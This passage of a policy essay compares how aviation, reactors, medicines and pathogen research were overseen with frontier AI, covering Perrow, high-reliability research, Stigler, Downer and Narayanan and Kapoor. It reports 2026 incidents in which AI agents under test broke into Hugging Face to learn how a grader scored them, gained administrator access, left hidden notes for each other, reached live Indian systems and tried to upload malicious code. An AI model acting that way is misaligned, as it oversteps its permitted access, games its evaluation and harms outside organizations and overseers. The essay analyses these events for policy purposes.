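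A lack of information or authority explains more of what went wrong in Washington. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the center was only marginally involved in the decisions about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6, and that the Fable order came out of a struggle among people with access to the president. Kessler, the export-control official, had suggested to Congress that the center supplied the evaluation, but even if it did, it didn't have the power to decide. IFP adds that companies keep secret much of what they know about their models, and that briefings for policymakers are rare and vague.

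Some failures would probably have happened even with more expert staff. OpenAI had skilled staff, its own records and full authority over its agents, and still didn't notice them breaking into Hugging Face. UK AISI's agents took unsanctioned actions despite the institute's expertise. IFP describes testing for hidden backdoors and for resistance to attack as an open research problem, so doubling testers' salaries wouldn't produce a reliable test next year.

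Officials can still manage a danger they don't fully understand if they have the authority to wait, as Frances Kelsey did with thalidomide.

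## Whether the record carries over to AI

Methods that made one technology safe may do little for another. How far the record of overseeing aircraft, reactors and laboratories applies to frontier AI depends on why oversight worked or failed in those fields. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow started work on his theory after the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979 and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) summarize and criticize it in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. The argument has four steps:

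1. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that the designers didn't expect and the operators can't understand in time.
2. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part quickly affects the others, so operators have little chance to step in.
3. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled will therefore eventually have an accident that good management could not have prevented.
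4. Extra safety devices add complexity, so they create new ways to fail.

A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a canceled history lecture rarely affects the chemistry labs. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. Perrow thought nuclear plants were both complex and tightly coupled, and concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

Dulac and colleagues agree that safety devices can backfire. The Fermi 1 reactor partially melted down in 1966 because a piece of zirconium that engineers had added for safety broke off and blocked the coolant. But they point out that Perrow considers only one way to make a system safer, adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts. They can prepare for accidents they haven't foreseen too, since lifeboats are useful whatever makes a ship sink.

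The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's theory to the breach of Hugging Face. The agents' behavior was complex. They discovered they could leave notes for one another on an internal server for software packages, according to The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*.

The published timeline doesn't look like tight coupling, though. The same article reports that agents in an earlier training run got onto the internet within two weeks and had administrator access within six, and that people noticed only when the agents crashed the server. Someone watching closely would have had weeks to step in, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had a few hours. Better management could probably have prevented the breach. Perrow's theory may fit AI better if companies connect large numbers of agents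 to banks, hospitals and one another, because a fault could then spread before anyone understood it.

### Organizations that rarely fail

Another group of researchers studied organizations that seemed to run dangerous systems safely, including two aircraft carriers and American air traffic control. Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini published one of the best-known accounts in 1991. The researchers identified several habits:

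- Leaders treat both safety and performance as priorities, and everyone agrees on this.
- Central rules are strict, but people on the spot can act on their own judgment. A junior sailor who sees a hazard on a carrier's deck can stop a landing.
- The organization studies its accidents and near misses.
- It has backups for important equipment and people.

Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the source of several of the nuclear false alarms described earlier, tested the two theories on American nuclear forces. These forces looked like a good case for the high-reliability school because they had discipline, money, many backups and no accidental nuclear explosion. But Sagan found that safety devices sometimes caused the danger, as the faulty sabotage alarm in Wisconsin did, and that people hid mistakes instead of learning from them. He concluded that Perrow's theory fit the evidence better.

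Sagan's evidence can't fully settle the dispute. Perrow's supporters can always say that the accident hasn't happened yet, and supporters of the high-reliability school can say that an organization that has an accident was never highly reliable.

Dulac and colleagues argue that the two theories describe different cases. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart, so one controller's mistake rarely spreads before someone corrects it. Researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with few consequences. These systems are loosely coupled, so their safety is consistent with Perrow's theory. They are also well understood. La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in such organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing".

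The space shuttle had more than 4,000 parts whose failure could destroy it, and at any given time NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in place that allowed it to fly despite unresolved problems. A frontier AI developer is more like NASA than like an aircraft carrier in peacetime, because its researchers don't fully understand their models and safety competes with other goals.

Dulac and colleagues' advice to separate a system's parts is still useful for AI. An advisory from CERT-In, the Indian government's team for cyber emergencies, recommends several ways for developers to do this: cutting test systems off from outside networks, using made-up targets and passwords, and having a test stop automatically if an agent touches someone else's computer (*The urgency for a large, well-armed AI defence force*, The New Indian Express). A company can do all of this without understanding why the agent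 tried to get out.

### Regulators who serve the industry

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler focused more on who benefits from regulation than on accidents. Governments can limit competition, fix prices and hand out subsidies. If a rule moves $200 million from 100 million customers to four firms, each customer loses $2 and each firm gains $50 million. The firms will pay lobbyists to get the rule, while most customers won't notice it. Because politicians need votes and money, Stigler expected industries to get the regulation they wanted.

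One of his tests used American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s. States tended to set higher limits where farmers owned more trucks and where railroads had less to lose from the competition.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss replied in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013) that people often allege capture without proving it. A regulator who agrees with a company may be short of staff, mistaken or right. To establish capture, Carpenter and Moss want evidence of what the public interest required, evidence that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and evidence that the industry deliberately caused the change.

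The case of Japan's nuclear regulators comes close to meeting that standard, because a government body asked plant operators to write the justification for a rule that saved them money. The evidence about AI is weaker. CAISI's decision to stop publishing evaluations is convenient for developers and probably bad for the public, but no public evidence shows that a developer asked for it, and OpenAI has called for more funding for the center. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* warns that AI companies could capture regulation by influencing which risks officials pay attention to. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this evidence justifies looking for capture but does not yet establish it.

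Stigler's theory also doesn't imply that captured rules will be weak. Large firms sometimes want strict rules that small competitors can't afford to follow, and Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has warned about this in AI. Someone who distrusts the companies could therefore cite the theory either against regulation or for more of it.

### How airliners became reliable

John Downer's *Rational Accidents* (2024) starts from the puzzle that engineers shouldn't be able to know that an airliner is as safe as it is. In his article *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he notes that an airliner's critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule in the first section, engineers would need about three billion hours of tests without a failure to show this, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 340 years.

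Engineers therefore have to rely on calculations and shorter tests, which always leave something out. To make a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, they have to anticipate the conditions it will meet in that time. For one failure in 100,000 hours, they have to anticipate conditions ten times rarer. Downer uses the term "rational accident" for a failure caused by a mistaken belief that experts had good reason to hold.

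Backups don't remove the problem. Suppose each of a plane's four engines has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all four is 1 in 10¹⁶. But if the plane also has a 1 in 10 million chance of flying into volcanic ash that stops every engine, the risk is about a billion times higher. In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet lost all four engines in volcanic ash over Indonesia, though the crew restarted them and landed. Downer (2009) argues in *When Failure is an Option* that regulators' reliance on backups leads to imperfect predictions for this kind of reason.

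Downer argues that aviation succeeded because the industry learned from its failures and changed its designs slowly. Investigators studied each crash and near miss for problems the tests had missed. Manufacturers often delayed or gave up promising new materials and layouts, so lessons from older aircraft still applied to newer ones. This took decades, during which many people died in crashes. Commercial flights had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown (Downer 2017, *Book Review*).

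On his account, there are also limits to what a regulator can do. Officials can demand more tests for a new design than for a "light modification" of an old one, but nobody can define a light modification precisely. Someone at the manufacturer has to judge honestly whether a change qualifies, often against the company's short-term interest. The 737 MAX shows how that can go wrong.

AI will probably produce plenty of failures to study. If people give a model's agents a million tasks a day, an error with a 1 in 10 million chance per task will happen about 18 times in six months. That may be enough to find the cause, if someone notices the errors. But by then the developer may have replaced the model with one trained differently, and nobody knows how many of the lessons will still apply.

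Some failures are less mysterious. The missing bolts on the 737 MAX in 2024 alarmed Downer because the mistake was so ordinary. AI had similar failures in 2026. CERT-In reported that models had reached the live systems of Indian organizations during tests, using passwords and settings that people had left exposed. Ordinary inspections could prevent many such incidents long before AI developers reach the limits that Downer describes.

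### Five technologies compared

These theories suggest several features that make a technology easier to oversee. The table covers civilian uses, and its entries on regulators mostly describe the United States.

| Feature | Aviation | Reactors | Medicines | Pathogen research | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent small failures | Yes; crews and mechanics have reported millions of problems | Partly; faults are common, but meltdowns are rare | Yes; side effects appear in trials and in ordinary use | Partly; small infections reveal little about pandemics | Yes; 2026 had many, but developers hold most of the records |
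| Slow change of design | Yes; new airliners build on proven ones | Yes; a plant runs for decades | Yes; an approved drug stays the same | Partly; safety cabinets change slowly, experiments quickly | No; new models arrive every few months |
| Measurable hazard | Yes; crashes are easy to count | Partly; radiation is measurable, but the risk of meltdown is only an estimate | Yes; trials compare patients with and without the drug | Partly; scientists can rank known germs but not always altered ones | Partly; tests measure hacking skill, but not the chance of losing control |
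| Physical bottleneck | Yes; few companies can build an airliner | Yes; reactors need nuclear fuel and large sites | Partly; factories are easy to inspect, but many ingredients are common | Weak; samples are small and much of the equipment is ordinary | Partly; training takes many advanced chips, but copying a model doesn't |
| Regulator who can verify claims | Mostly; the FAA has thousands of safety staff but relies on Boeing's too | Yes; the NRC has about 30 staff per reactor | Yes; the FDA reviews trial data and inspects factories | Partly; officials inspect laboratories, which report their own accidents | Weak; testers are skilled, but depend on developers for access |
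| Proof of safety before use | Yes; a new type of aircraft needs FAA approval | Yes; a plant needs a license | Yes; a drug needs FDA approval | Partly; only work with listed organisms needs registration | No; the United States, the EU and Britain require no approval |

Frontier AI differs most from the safest technologies in how fast its designs change and in how little its developers have to prove. Only the burden of proof is easy to change by law, and Congress did so for medicines in 1962. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and companies have to show that their products meet the standard, whereas AI developers mostly govern themselves.

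A regulator's ability to verify claims also depends on how much time it has. UK AISI's periods for testing models before release have reportedly shrunk from five weeks to five days, according to The New Indian Express. If so, the institute could learn less about each model even if it hired twice as many testers.

Pathogen research is the closest match to AI in the table, and one episode in its history offers some hope. In the 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, which they could do with ordinary equipment in city laboratories. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes how leading researchers called for a voluntary pause and met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to draft safety rules. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned these rules into guidelines for the scientists it funded.

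In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, a local board met twice a week that autumn and asked for regular inspections, which went beyond the federal rules. The city passed its own law in February 1977 and then became a center of the biotechnology industry. So local people with no special expertise regulated a new technology within a few years without driving it away. The episode is weaker evidence that the rules prevented accidents, because scientists later concluded that most of the experiments were less dangerous than they had feared.

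### Lessons from nuclear weapons and power

Nuclear technology is one of the most common comparisons in writing about AI policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology and sorts them into four areas.

Accounts of the early years of nuclear technology differ on secrecy. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard tried, with limited success, to stop his colleagues from publishing work on fission. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Soviet physicists noticed that American papers had become scarcer and took this as confirmation that a bomb was possible. Toby Ord, one of the researchers Hatz reviews, concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that a lab can't count on having time to solve safety problems just before it builds a dangerous system, because its rivals will probably be close behind.

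Researchers in international strategy tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI as a whole, since most uses of AI aren't weapons. In one model of a technology race, investment in safety can increase risk by encouraging a company to deploy a less mature system sooner. Fable 5 shows how this could happen, because its stronger safeguards let Anthropic offer the public a model it otherwise gave only to trusted partners.

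Many works in the review discuss an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, and most stress the difficulties. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but software is easy to hide and changes quickly. Mauricio Baker is more hopeful and argues in one study that inspectors could check the advanced chips needed to train AI models. But even a perfect count of chips would miss a model that someone had already trained and copied, a problem with no close equivalent in nuclear technology.

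The most optimistic works are about safety rules within one country. They propose that developers must show that certain risks are below a preset limit, as nuclear operators do, and that companies should decide beforehand which incidents they must report.

The comparison is also weak because governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies lead in AI. Hiroshima left little doubt about what a nuclear weapon could do, but there is no similar agreement about the risks of AI. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful without being close. It gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence and examples of failed ideas to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it as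 a way to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that protected one country's lead would probably fail for the same reason.

Hatz's case for comparing AI with nuclear technology has a selection problem. She included only works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so her review shows how people who find the comparison useful apply it, but not how many researchers find it useful or whether any of the recommendations would work.

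### The case that AI is ordinary enough

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for relying on existing institutions. A technology can be important and still be "normal" in their sense. In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that AI could be as transformative as electricity, but that this would take decades, because people have to build products and reorganize their work before a new ability has much effect.

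Slow adoption gives institutions time to respond. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that it also acts as a test, because a company won't give a system an important job until the system has done well in less important ones. If a robot is told to get paperclips from a store as quickly as possible and steals them, its owner will shut it down long before anyone lets it run a factory.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that companies neglecting safety to get ahead of competitors is an old problem with known remedies. It happened with steamboats, meatpacking and early aviation until regulation made companies pay for the harm they caused. Among self-driving car companies, they note, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise, which lost its license and fell behind. (Four companies are too few to show that caution caused the success.)

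Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe caused by a misaligned AI, one that acts against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero, but more research could find out. Early in 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements later resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pay for research that could similarly reduce the uncertainty about AI.

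Their main policy is resilience, which means preparing to limit and recover from harm wherever it comes from. A model that writes a persuasive email lacks the information to determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would put most of the effort into email filters and secure browsers. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because many systems would then depend on the same few models.

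In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the two explain when they think a government has gone too far. They consider an intervention more extraordinary if it responds to a harm that hasn't happened, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which came a month later, did all three. The EU's AI Act is also precautionary, but elected legislators debated and passed it.

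They compare AI with nuclear weapons to show how burdensome such interventions can become. Treaties, inspections and even military action have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but only because a bomb requires enriched uranium or something equally hard to get. They expect AI restrictions to delay dangerous abilities by a few months at most, because other developers will catch up.

### Replies, and the evidence of 2026

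*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology isn't necessarily like earlier ones just because its effects are gradual. The objection is logically fair, since a disease can spread slowly and still be unlike any that doctors have treated. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom the 2026 essay answers, worries that AI keeps developing abilities that surprise even its developers. AI regulators may therefore have to consider whether next year's model will be able to design viruses, while airline regulators don't have to check new planes for abilities unrelated to flying.

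Some people who build AI now make stronger claims. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in late 2026 that people could lose control of AI that improves itself. Wang knows the technology well, but Meta benefits when people believe it is building something extraordinarily powerful.

The incidents of 2026 count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They expected unreliable systems to fail in unimportant settings before anyone trusted them with important ones. But OpenAI's agents were still in a test when they broke into Hugging Face, and nobody had trusted them with access to another company. They attacked it to learn how an automated grader was scoring them. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted in their 2025 essay that agents chasing a score this way would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in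 the real world. These agents were effective enough that Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its infrastructure, according to The New Indian Express.

Narayanan and Kapoor also thought that a country with poor safety rules would mainly hurt itself, so governments would have little reason to compete by lowering standards. The Indian cases make that less convincing. CERT-In didn't name the developers, but the leading ones are mostly American or Chinese, so the harm probably came from abroad. None of the affected organizations seems to have noticed the harm until developers told the authorities.

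Other evidence from 2026 supports them. The agents in India got in through ordinary lapses that better security would have fixed. Hugging Face disclosed that it detected its intruders with AI tools and then used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 of their actions. Albergotti (2026) draws the opposite lesson in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, arguing that the attack tested the use of AI to defend against AI, which "came up short". Both views are partly right, because the tools detected the attack and helped explain it but didn't keep the agents out.

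In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) respond to this summer's incidents by seeking a middle ground between cybersecurity experts and AI safety researchers. They describe further incidents, including one in which OpenAI agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. AI safety researchers mostly see these events as alignment failures, and expect such failures to become harder to fix as agents learn to hide their reasoning. The incidents can't yet show which group is right, because loose security and misaligned goals both contributed.

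The internet's early history gives some support to each side. In November 1988 a student's experimental program, the Morris worm, got out of control and infected about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The Foundation for American Innovation recounts that officials announced a national response team within about five weeks. The team started with four part-time workers, and building trust and common standards between such teams around the world took about another 15 years. Existing institutions adapted without banning computers or requiring a special license to use one. But if similar work for AI also takes 15 years, developers will have replaced their models dozens of times before it is finished.

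AI could be treated as an ordinary technology and still be strictly regulated. Airliners and medicines are ordinary technologies, and both need approval before use. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* dismisses fears of human extinction but still calls for independent experts to test and approve the most powerful AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree, and regard licenses for AI models as an extraordinary measure that would need much stronger justification.

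Narayanan and Kapoor's own policy of resilience also depends on competent government, because agencies must fund defenses, share warnings quickly and help hospitals, schools and power companies that can't protect themselves. In the May 2026 essay, they admit that the US government isn't known for being good at this and call its record on resilience "underwhelming". They note that people on both sides of the argument support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, yet the federal government had taken no concrete action even on those. In December the federal arrangements for auditing frontier developers were still voluntary.
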